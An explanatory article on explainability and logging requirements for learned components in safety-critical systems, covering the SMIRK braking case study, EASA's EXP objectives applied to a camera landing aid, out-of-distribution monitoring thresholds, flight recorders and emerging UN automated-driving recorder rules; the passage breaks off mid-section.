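# Explainability and runtime logging requirements for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

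## What the requirements ask for, and why learned components differ

Explainability and runtime logging requirements are rules for machine-learned software in systems that can hurt people. Regulators and standards bodies write them for aircraft, cars and medical devices. The European aviation agency, for example, has objectives for both explainability and recording. For explainability, regulators and standards bodies ask that people be able to understand why the software did what it did, but most of the concrete obligations concern data. The system must record what happens while it runs and sometimes send that information to people elsewhere, and the manufacturer must check the accumulated records for signs of decline.

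*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown of reactors. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples closely enough. Models that process camera images are nearly always neural networks, whose parameters are called weights.

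### A camera that can trigger the brakes

Pedestrian emergency braking is a convenient example because it combines hand-written and learned software, and one such system is open to inspection. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the code, data and full safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car.

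SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and hand-written code calculates the time to collision from the relative speeds. If that time falls below four seconds, a neural network processes the camera image and returns a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian, with a confidence score for each box. A second learned model, the anomaly detector, compares the image with the training data to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the component's training and test data. Hand-written sanity rules then filter the remaining detections, for example by rejecting a pedestrian that appears to be in mid-air. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

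The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not one, which engineers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard and ghost braking as the harder one to control, because a driver can still brake when the system doesn't but cannot counteract braking without cause. They also kept the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system should work, very small: single-lane rural roads, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

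### Three duties on three time scales

Even in such a small domain, the camera network will make mistakes. The National Academies cite 97.0 percent as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which is an error rate of 3.0 percent. They compare this with one in a billion, a common baseline error rate for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. Better design of the system around the network can narrow that gap, but testing before release cannot rule out errors in service, and someone has to deal with those that occur.

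The people who must judge the system are rarely in the car. They include investigators who arrive afterwards, remote operators in control rooms, and engineers at the manufacturer who read files from a whole fleet. These remote observers rely on stored or transmitted data, and what they need depends largely on how soon they have to decide.

A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, internal states or events that the system makes automatically as it runs. After a single event, accident investigators, regulators or the manufacturer's own engineers use the log to decide which part failed, whether the car was inside its ODD at the time, and whether other cars with the same software would do the same. The National Academies want operators of learned systems to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, much as civil aviation already does, and want processes that force upgrades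 to remove the causes. The second demand is much harder to satisfy from a log, because engineers have to know why a failure happened to remove its cause, and a finding such as "the camera network failed" tells them only where it happened.

Live streaming serves an observer who can still change the outcome. This observer, who may be a remote operator or another computer program, decides whether to let the system continue, take over from it or stop it. A remote operator could not usefully step in during the last four seconds before a collision, so the decision has to come earlier, for example whether the car should keep driving as the light fades. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, therefore recommends monitoring the assumptions on which the safety case rests, such as the minimum lighting for visual sensors. The British Institution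 of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds that warnings should require as little understanding as possible of how the AI processes data, and that designers must allow for the time a person needs to understand the situation. A good stream is therefore selective, because an operator would be worse off with every internal value of the network on screen than with three well-chosen signals.

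One candidate is a confidence estimate, the number a component gives for how likely its output is to be right. It helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. The National Academies give the example of a component that puts the probability at 0.99 that a pedestrian will go to one of several listed places. The pedestrian must then go to one of those places in 99 percent of such cases. Another candidate is an automatic monitor, which needs something to check against. A monitor can work like an alarm for conventional systems with a clear safety specification, but for a learned system with only samples to go by, it has to predict whether the current input is safe, according to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). Developers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying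 training data and runtime monitors* (2023) named the lack of suitable conditions to check as one of their main difficulties. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi and Trapp (2025) built a monitor that also describes, in terms people can read, how operating conditions affect the reliability of the perception component. On a single dataset, it improved safety more than competing monitors did while keeping the system available.

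Trend monitoring uses records from thousands of trips to look for slow changes that no single record shows. Engineers call these changes drift, whether they occur in the component's inputs or in how well it handles them. The observer, who may be a safety team at the manufacturer, an auditor or a regulator, has to decide whether performance is declining and, if so, whether to retrain the component, narrow its ODD or withdraw it. The National Academies treat degradation after deployment as well known and ask for both monitoring built into the system and periodic re-evaluation by auditors.

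For the emergency brake, ghost braking is easy to find in fleet data because the car stops hard when nothing is there. A missed pedestrian who jumped clear leaves almost no trace, since the system recorded "no pedestrian" for those frames. To count such misses, somebody has to look at stored images or compare the camera with another sensor. It is also not settled who should do this work. Interviewees from industry in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) gave very diverse answers on who should monitor a deployed model, and they disagreed on whether to monitor the model or the data.

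### How engineers trace conventional safety software

Engineers of conventional safety software record which requirements their code fulfils. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the simplest way to do this. The engineer who writes a function puts the identifier of the requirement it fulfils, say REQ_123, in a comment directly above the function. Few requirements are concrete enough for that at first, so engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, defines a low-level requirement as one from which a programmer can write source code without further information.

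Tests belong to the same chain, and the links run in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle that every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that code nobody can trace may be superfluous or may introduce a function nobody wanted, and that a requirement without code probably means somebody forgot to implement it.

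An ordinary log is informative because of this trail. Suppose the emergency brake logs a distance of 45 metres and a closing speed of 12 metres per second. The time to collision is then 3.75 seconds, which is below four, so the rule fired and the camera image went to the network. If the log showed the same two numbers but no call to the network, an engineer would go to the line with the comparison, read the requirement above it and look up the test that should have caught the fault. The developers in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* spoke of causal cascades, which describe how a fault in one software component spreads until the system fails. Tracing a fault this way usually works, but it can fail, for instance when two processes get out of sync or when the requirement itself was wrong.

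### The same log from a neural network

The camera network has requirements too. SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" into a requirement that the component identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under four seconds. From the "only if" they made a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. Below these stand numerical targets:

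- an accuracy of 93 percent for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- a false negative rate (the share of pedestrians missed) of no more than 7 percent within 50 metres;
- in 99 percent of all runs of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image.

The chain from requirements to code stops at the learned component, because no requirement describes what a shoulder or a walking leg looks like in pixels and no line of code implements such a description.

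Aravantinos and Diehl argue that requirements for a neural network cannot be broken down further than a task such as "recognise a pedestrian". If engineers could divide that task into smaller problems, they could program the solutions by hand, and they turn to neural networks where such attempts have failed. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace the low-level requirements with the training data, the network architecture and the settings of the training run. They note that training produces a set of values in memory and leaves the code unchanged. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that nobody can in practice map these values to particular functions, so a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. Its workaround is to treat the model as low-level requirements only, which is acceptable for Level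 D software because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that low criticality level.

An engineer can still log everything the network does: the input image of 752 by 480 pixels, the intermediate values of every layer, and the output list of boxes with scores. But the log won't show a rule that fired, because the network has no such rules. It performs practically the same multiplications and additions whether or not the image contains a pedestrian, so a list of the executed lines of code would look alike in both cases. Only the numbers differ, and none of them can be traced to a requirement. The National Academies even call it impossible to find errors or gaps in coverage by inspecting the internals of large models.

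Traceability fails for neural networks because the link from requirement to behaviour is missing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the failure partly to networks being non-deterministic, but this is misleading for a network with frozen weights. Such a network gives the same output for the same image, apart from small numerical differences between processors, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology accordingly describes the product of training as a deterministic algorithm. Investigators can therefore reproduce what the network did by running the same model again on the recorded inputs.

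Investigators need to know which model was running. Aravantinos and Diehl note that developers easily lose track of which version of a dataset was used for which network, so a log without the model's version number may be of little use a year later. They also propose sorting the training images by kind of situation, such as a roundabout or a one-way street, and linking each image to its kind. An investigator could then at least check whether the training data contained anything like the scene of the accident.

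A hand-written function that returns a wrong result for a valid input has a bug, but the camera network may miss a pedestrian in one frame and still meet its specification, which allows for some misses. Checking whether the network meets its 7 percent limit therefore requires many records, not just those from a single crash.

### A record and an explanation

A record describes what happened, while an explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to differ. People often expect a record to contain an explanation. With conventional software it nearly does, because the record and the source code together amount to one. For example, anyone with the source code can work out that, at a distance of 50 metres, the four-second rule fires only at closing speeds above 12.5 metres per second.

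The next example is a hypothetical failure of the camera network in a system based on SMIRK. On a clear day, a car driving along a country road at 50 km/h hits a pedestrian in a long dark coat who was crossing in front of a ploughed field. According to the log, the time to collision fell below four seconds when the pedestrian was about 56 metres away. The camera delivers ten images a second, so the network received about 40 images between then and the impact. It detected the pedestrian only in the last four, and the brakes came on far too late. The anomaly detector raised no alarm.

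The radar worked, the four-second rule fired, and the brakes responded as soon as they received a command. Speed and daylight were within the ODD. The investigator can therefore rule out the conventional parts of the system and attribute the failure to the camera network. If the scene was unlike the training data, the anomaly detector failed too.

It is still not known why the network returned nothing for 3.6 seconds. The coat may have stood out too little against the soil, it may have hidden the legs, which the network may rely on to detect people, or the person may have been too close to the edge of the image. If the first explanation is right, the network would have detected the same person in a light coat of the same length; if the second, in a short dark coat; if the third, nearer the centre of the image. Each explanation calls for a different repair. A manufacturer who settles on the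 wrong one may add thousands of images of dark clothing, see the test results improve, and ship a network that still misses people in long pale coats. Lowering the score at which the system accepts a detection might have helped in all three cases, but it would also have led to more ghost braking.

The investigator can test such claims by lightening the coat in the stored images and running the network again. However, the record does not show which changes are worth trying, and an image can be changed in an enormous number of ways. Post hoc explanation methods, which analyse a model after training, are meant to narrow the search, but their results also need to be tested.

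### Explainability in ISO/IEC TS 6254

The formal vocabulary is wider than this. ISO/IEC (2025), the joint standards work of two international organisations, defines explainability in its technical specification TS 6254 as the property of an AI system that allows "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. It gives interpretability no separate meaning. Some circles use that word for the same concept, the specification notes, and it declines to draw a distinction. (Others do draw one: Borg and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as an active one, and state that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs.)

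ISO/IEC does distinguish an explanation, which is the result of expressing a reason so that humans can understand it, from an interpretation, which is the result of a human understanding a reason. A model has intrinsic interpretability if its structure or content makes its criteria and decision process understandable. The four-second rule meets this definition, but the camera network does not. According to a note in the specification, a structure with millions of parameters usually does not meet it.

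The difficulty is that "reason" can mean either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that did affect a particular decision, while a justification identifies causes that would be sufficient for it, without claiming that they affected it. For example, "the coat was dark and the contrast poor" is a reasonable justification for missing the pedestrian even if contrast played no part, and under the specification, stating it counts as giving an explanation. The specification also accepts that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what produced the output. That may suit a loan applicant who wants to know what he could change. An accident investigator needs the rationale, and the test of what would have had to differ is a way to insist on it.

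ISO/IEC defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system to its stakeholders, and explicitly treats it as separate from explainability. A log given to an investigator seems to fit this definition much better than the definition of explainability. Under these definitions, a manufacturer could meet every recording requirement without explaining anything.

The specification also distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model generally makes predictions, from local ones, which describe how it made a single prediction. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward assigns global explanations mainly to developers, who want to predict and correct bad behaviour, and local ones to end users and accident investigation. The Institution of Engineering and Technology asks for both. Neither can replace the other. Tests on ten thousand images might show that the camera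 network depends heavily on seeing legs, which would be useful to anyone monitoring the fleet, but the network could still have missed the pedestrian in the dark coat because she was at the edge of the frame.

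## Aviation: the European agency's explainability and recording objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which contains nine objectives on explainability and recording, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. The first three concern explanations in the ordinary sense. The other six cover confidence estimates, monitoring and recording, and are much more specific.

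EASA describes the contents of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance. The paper is not law, but EASA can bring these objectives into an individual certification project. Issue 02 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2).

EASA also separates explanations by audience. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need information while they work, which EASA covers in separate objectives under human factors. EXP-01 to EXP-09 mainly serve engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators who examine the system before or after it operates.

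### Choosing an explanation method

EXP-01 requires the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list everyone, other than the end users, who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise. EXP-02 requires the applicant to describe what each of them needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. EXP-03 requires the applicant to identify and document methods that meet these needs.

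EASA divides explainability methods into global and local ones, much as ISO/IEC divides explanations. The global methods, which explain the model as a whole, include filter visualisations, generative methods and searches for the input that most strongly activates part of the network. The local methods, which explain a single output, include local approximation (fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input), displays of the network's internal activity, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced the output. The list applies mainly to convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images. EASA calls it illustrative and expects it to change as research and standards progress.

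EXP-03 therefore specifies a result that applicants have no settled method for reaching. An applicant can document a saliency method, but the certifier has no agreed test for whether its maps accurately reflect what the network did.

This matters more because EASA doubts that the rest of the process makes the network understandable. The agency replaces the traceability of conventional software with a process called learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, sets out the steps. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, assemble data that match them, train the model, test it on data it has not seen, and verify it again on the flight hardware. A separate check at the end confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

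EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence that this process provides. It also concedes that the process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly if the model is a neural network. Explanation methods have to supply the missing transparency, but EASA gives only an illustrative list of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in other objectives: EASA tells developers what to achieve and leaves the tools and processes open. There is a reasonable case for this, since a method fixed in 2024 might have been obsolete by the time anyone certified a system that used it. The drawback is that each project has to negotiate its own methods.

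### Confidence estimates and monitoring

EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how reliable its output is, based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty. For example, a system that locates a runway in camera images could output a small region that should contain the true position of a runway corner in 95 percent of frames. EXP-04 does not explicitly require calibration, but the objective would achieve little without it.

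Uncertainty also has two sources, which engineers call aleatoric and epistemic. Haze that blurs the corner causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training images won't remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training, for example if the developers collected few images of runways beside water. A network can learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty fairly directly, because hazy training images come with larger errors. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate, because the images missing from training are also missing from the calibration tests.

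The next three objectives require the system to monitor itself while it runs:

- EXP-05: the inputs stay within the component's ODD, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: the outputs stay within the specified limits of performance.
- EXP-07: the confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level.

EXP-08 adds the results of all these checks to the data that the applicant must record.

EASA uses the term ODD more narrowly than the car industry. As Werner and colleagues point out, carmakers apply it to the operating conditions of the whole system. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain and reserves ODD for the conditions under which the learned component must perform, which can include the brightness and contrast of an image.

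EXP-06 is hard to apply literally because performance means closeness to the true value, which is not available in flight. The system can compare its output with another sensor's, or reject an output that is physically impossible, such as an aircraft that appears to jump 50 metres sideways between two frames. These checks will not catch an error that is physically plausible and that no other sensor can detect.

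EASA requires companies to revisit these limits whenever they reuse an approved model in a new installation or on a different processor. They can keep some of their earlier evidence, but EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again. That seems right for monitoring limits in particular, because a camera on another aircraft may sit at a different height and angle. A limit tuned on the first aircraft could then produce constant alarms on the second.

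### Three uses of recorded data

EXP-09, the recording objective, requires the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, afterwards, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. Recording should start automatically by the time the system starts and continue at least until it stops. EASA distinguishes three uses of the data.

An operator, such as an airline, uses the recorded data to judge whether its flights are safe and whether its precautions work. EASA's model for this is flight data monitoring, in which an operator collects and analyses parameters from routine flights. Operators of some categories of large aeroplane must already have such a programme. If the data showed that crews keep following the system's guidance after a warning, the operator might change their training.

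The designer uses the recorded data to check the approved system in service for deviations from expected behaviour, problems in its interaction with people or other systems, and drift in its inputs away from the assumptions in the operational design domain (ODD).

For both uses, the data must be sufficient to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation, to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation (and, as far as possible, before it), and to follow trends over longer periods. The people entitled to the data need timely and complete access, tools that make the data readable, and a way to process the data automatically. Neither use requires a crash-protected recorder.

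Accident investigators need a record that survives the accident and lets them accurately reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before it, find any point at which cooperation between the system and its user broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour. This may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation. For airborne systems, EASA expects a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for a long time without power, and equipment that helps searchers find it. EASA considers only official safety investigations here. These aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish the responsibility of individuals.

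One recorder may serve more than one use, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recording system to one inside the AI-based system.

These provisions are clear about facts and times, but "deviation from the expected behaviour" is less clear when the component is a neural network. The network's specification allows a certain share of misses, so the applicant has to decide how many misses, over what period, count as a deviation worth recording.

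### The objectives applied to a landing camera

EASA tested parts of its guidance by applying them to a visual landing system from Daedalean. The system is for general aviation, which includes most small private aircraft, and works in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image and then locates its corners. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, smooths the result over time, and displays how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path, sideways and vertically. Although this information is only advisory, EASA assumes that the system can contribute to failures as severe as "hazardous", the second most severe category in aviation.

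The published use case discusses only two of the nine objectives, EXP-03 and EXP-09. For EXP-03, Daedalean used saliency maps to check whether the network relied on things that only some runways have, such as unusual markings or neighbouring objects. The table applies EXP-04 through EXP-09 to the system as EASA and Daedalean describe it.

| Objective | Application to the landing system | Data to record |
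|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Estimate the uncertainty of the corners and of the aircraft's position | Uncertainty estimates and validity flags for all outputs |
| EXP-05 | Compare altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, brightness and contrast with their limits; test whether the image resembles the training data | The measured values, the similarity score and any alarm |
| EXP-06 | Compare the calculated position with GPS and, where the airport has one, the radio-based instrument landing system | Both positions and the difference between them |
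| EXP-07 | Disable the guidance when the uncertainty exceeds its limit | The time and cause of each shutdown, and the time the guidance returned |
| EXP-08 | Pass the results of the three checks to the recorder | All the results above, with time stamps |
| EXP-09 | Preserve the sequence of inputs, outputs and pilot actions | Camera images, corner positions, glide path deviations, the runway the pilot selected and what the display showed |

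The images take up by far the most storage. The network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, each about 0.79 megabytes without compression. At an assumed 30 frames a second, that is 1.4 gigabytes a minute, or 85 gigabytes an hour. Recording 20 output values of four bytes each for each frame would take less than 9 megabytes an hour. Ordinary image compression would reduce the image data, but it changes pixels, so the network might respond differently in a later test.

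EASA's use case allows a system with limited storage to record only the outputs, or only the situations in which the uncertainty is high or another sensor disagrees. Recording only the outputs is hard to reconcile with EASA's own provisions for EXP-09, which call for the sequence of inputs as well as outputs. If the network misidentified a taxiway as the runway beside it, the outputs would show when the error began and how far off the guidance was, but without the images nobody could rerun the network to find out what caused it.

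Recording by trigger is better in this case, because GPS would show that the aircraft was lined up too far to one side. To preserve the moments before the trigger, the system would have to hold recent images in a buffer, which takes about 0.7 gigabytes for thirty seconds. But a trigger can only react to errors that one of the checks detects. Half a degree of error in the glide path, 500 metres before touchdown, is about four metres of height. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by that much vertically, so it might miss the error. If the network is also confident, nothing triggers a recording, and the system discards the images that an engineer would most want to see.

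EASA's provision on crashworthy memory also poses a problem for small aircraft. It applies to any airborne AI-based system, whereas crash-protected flight recorders are compulsory on large aeroplanes and large helicopters. Read literally, the provision would require a crashworthy recorder in light aircraft that have never needed one, just because they carry an advisory display. EASA intends to adjust the explainability objectives mainly according to how critical a system is, which may soften the requirement. The use case does not mention crashworthy storage.

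### Setting the check for unfamiliar inputs

For the range half of EXP-05, the software simply compares the altitude or the image brightness with a minimum and a maximum. The distribution half is needed because an image can pass all these tests and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, low sun on a wet runway may produce an image with normal average brightness and contrast but a streak of glare where the centre line should be.

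Performance guarantees depend on this second half because engineers estimate a network's error rate from test images, and the estimate carries over to new images only if they come from the same distribution. Cima and colleagues therefore call the check an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

In a typical check, engineers first choose a score that measures how unfamiliar an image is, such as its distance from the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. They score a large set of images that they know are within the ODD and did not use in training. Then they set a threshold so that nearly all of these images, say 99 percent, score below it. In flight, the software scores every frame and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

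The landing use case mentions ODIN, a score Daedalean used when checking whether its dataset was complete. ODIN relies on a classifier's own output. It rescales the class scores and slightly alters the image to favour the top class. These changes tend to affect familiar images more than unfamiliar ones, so the top score separates the two groups better.

With the threshold at 99 percent, one familiar frame in a hundred triggers a false alarm. At 30 frames a second, that is 18 false alarms a minute, or 54 on a three-minute approach. Since the landing system disables its guidance when it detects an out-of-distribution image, the display would flicker off every few seconds in ordinary weather.

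If one frame in 10,000 is out of distribution and the check catches 95 percent of those, it would raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one, and a pilot would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also let more unfamiliar images through. To limit false alarms to one in 100 three-minute approaches, the rate per frame has to fall to about two in a million. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 1.6 million independent frames without a false alarm. That would be 15 hours of video if every frame counted as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so engineers would need video of a great many different approaches.

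Engineers can instead require several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in nine hours if frames were independent, but glare that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in each of the next ten, so the gain is much smaller. The 54 false alarms may therefore come in a few bursts, which is less annoying for the pilot but leaves longer gaps in the guidance.

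Engineers can measure the false alarm rate by collecting many familiar images, but they can't measure the detection rate the same way because they have no representative sample of everything outside the ODD. They can test the check on fog, snow or photographs of motorways, but the share it detects will depend on which of these they pick. A claim that a check detects 95 percent of out-of-distribution inputs therefore applies only to the collection used in the test.

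Finally, the score measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the network's output is wrong. The network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, such as a normal runway with an unusual building next to it, and it may make an error on an image that closely resembles its training data. EASA therefore has good reason to require checks of confidence and output as well. These checks are not fully independent, though. If the confidence estimate comes from the same network, the conditions that cause errors in the output may also make the estimate wrong.

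### The view of engineers who specify monitors

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* examines how people choose such limits in practice. It is based on interviews with ten practitioners, eight from industry and two from academia. The five participating companies worked in telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and the optimisation of deep learning for small devices, and none was an aviation company. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the analysis identified 17 challenges in six groups.

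Five interviewees had difficulty defining metrics and limits for a monitor. They had confidence scores, but did not know how high a score had to be or how it related to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" EXP-04 and EXP-07 require companies to define these metrics and limits, but a company could implement both objectives and still not know what can go wrong.

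Four interviewees said they could see only what went into the model and what came out. One of them, who develops and tests automated driving functions, said the reason was commercial as well as technical, because the model's supplier did not want to disclose the details. No explanation method will help when a supplier withholds details, but a certification authority could help by insisting on access. The study's first recommendation is to avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, because it stops engineers from working out how the model can fail.

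Monitors also use computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they can delay the system they monitor. One interviewee reported that a second check lowered the share of correct detections because the monitor also rejects some correct outputs. Another objected to the habit of treating the model as unsafe and basing the entire safety argument on the monitor, and thought safety should come from both together. The study recommends dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, partly so that monitors can be smaller and faster.

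Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the researchers relied on company contacts to suggest participants. Aircraft developers plausibly face the same difficulties, since their sensors and networks are similar. They may be better off in one respect, because EASA has at least written objectives for learned components, while the interviewees complained that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, gives no failure rates for software.

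### Flight recorders and the transmission of data

For decades, aircraft have carried flight data recorders, which store quantities such as airspeed, altitude and control positions, each with a fixed engineering meaning. If a recording shows that a control surface moved without a command from the pilot, investigators know which parts of the aircraft could have moved it. The landing system's position and glide path deviation could be recorded in the same way. But an investigator can see the runway clearly in the system's camera images and still not know why the network failed to detect it.

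Rerunning the model on the images also requires knowing which version was in use, which the provisions for EXP-09 do not list among the recorded data. EASA covers versions, archiving and retention periods under a separate objective on configuration management, so the information should exist, but someone has to match it to the aircraft and date.

Conventional recorders normally stay with the wreckage. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to recover its recorders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, later adopted a standard under which newly designed large airliners must have a means of making flight recorder data available in a timely manner. The standard does not prescribe a technique, so a manufacturer can install a recorder that separates from the aircraft and floats,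 or transmit the data before impact.

The ICAO standard is the nearest precedent in aviation for a duty to stream data, but it serves investigators after the event and does not rely on anyone on the ground intervening. EXP-01 to EXP-09 contain no duty to transmit data during flight. The "timely" access that EASA wants for operators and designers concerns monitoring over many flights. For the landing system, the decision to stop is made on board. The software withdraws the guidance, and the pilot looks out of the window.

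The volume of data would make more than that difficult anyway. A common format for flight data recorders stores 1,024 words of 12 bits each second, or about 1.5 kilobytes. The landing system's uncompressed images would need roughly 15,000 times as much. Its 20 output values come to only 2.4 kilobytes a second, so an aircraft that can transmit its flight data could probably transmit these as well. A remote observer would then know the system's output and confidence, but no one could test why the system produced them until the aircraft landed.

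Airlines already analyse routine flight data through flight data monitoring programmes. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2024) proposed changes to improve how they do this. An airline with a working programme has people, software and procedures that it can also use for the outputs of a learned component. The landing system was meant for owners of a single light aircraft, who have none of these.

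### From concept paper to regulation

EASA began to turn the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the draft prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, the two levels that Issue 02 covers.

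The draft is generic, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the regulations for individual fields of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Issue 02 was therefore still guidance without legal force two and a half years after its publication.

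On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems (which EASA calls advanced automation). In Level 3 operations, the human user may be remote or absent. This would change the role of recorded data considerably, since a remote user cannot see the aircraft's surroundings directly and depends on what the aircraft transmits.

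Monitoring in service is also still an open question for regulators. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions that authorities might ask applicants, including how they detect and manage declining performance, drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Werner and colleagues expected ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American industry standard for certifying AI in aviation products, to be first published in 2026.

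The first practical test of these objectives is a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Daedalean developed PilotEye for aeroplanes with the American manufacturer Avidyne, and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Certification has been delayed repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that European and American regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. In October, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

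According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. CAPA does not name the system, but the description fits Daedalean's. All these reports describe certification as still to come, so it is unclear whether EASA or its American counterpart, the FAA, has certified the system.

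Daedalean applied for assurance Level C, the middle of five levels. The traceability workaround for Level D, one level below, is not available at Level C, so this case is a more serious test of learning assurance than a low-criticality product would be.

Soudain said that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detection system once it was in service. In Issue 02, this means that the designer records and analyses data from daily operation to find deviations and drift. CAPA gives no details of what the system would record. The designer could compare the camera's detections with the positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio. This would reveal many missed aircraft at little cost, but not gliders or old light aircraft that broadcast nothing, which are the ones a pilot most needs a camera to detect.

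## Road vehicles: the data recorder in the 2026 UN rules on automated driving

Road vehicles are ahead of aircraft in that an international regulation now makes a recorder a condition of approval. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), two closely matched texts on automated driving. Both set requirements for a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the vehicle function that records what an automated driving system did and when. "Automated" here covers only systems that do all the driving while they are switched on, although some of them may still ask a person to take over.

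### Crash recorders and the event list of Regulation 157

Most new cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR). It keeps overwriting a few seconds of data and saves them when an event such as an airbag firing suggests a crash. Under UN Regulation 160, which covers EDRs in cars, a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds also triggers the recording. The saved fields are mostly mechanical, such as speed, pedal positions, seat belts and acceleration. This is often enough with a human driver, because investigators can ask the driver about the rest. When an automated system is driving, there may be no human witness to a collision. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) gives this as the reason for a common record format.

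The speed trigger is also poor at detecting collisions with pedestrians. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries them along, the car slows by only 2 km/h, a quarter of the threshold. Regulation 160 has a further trigger for cars with protective devices such as a pop-up bonnet, but many cars have no such device.

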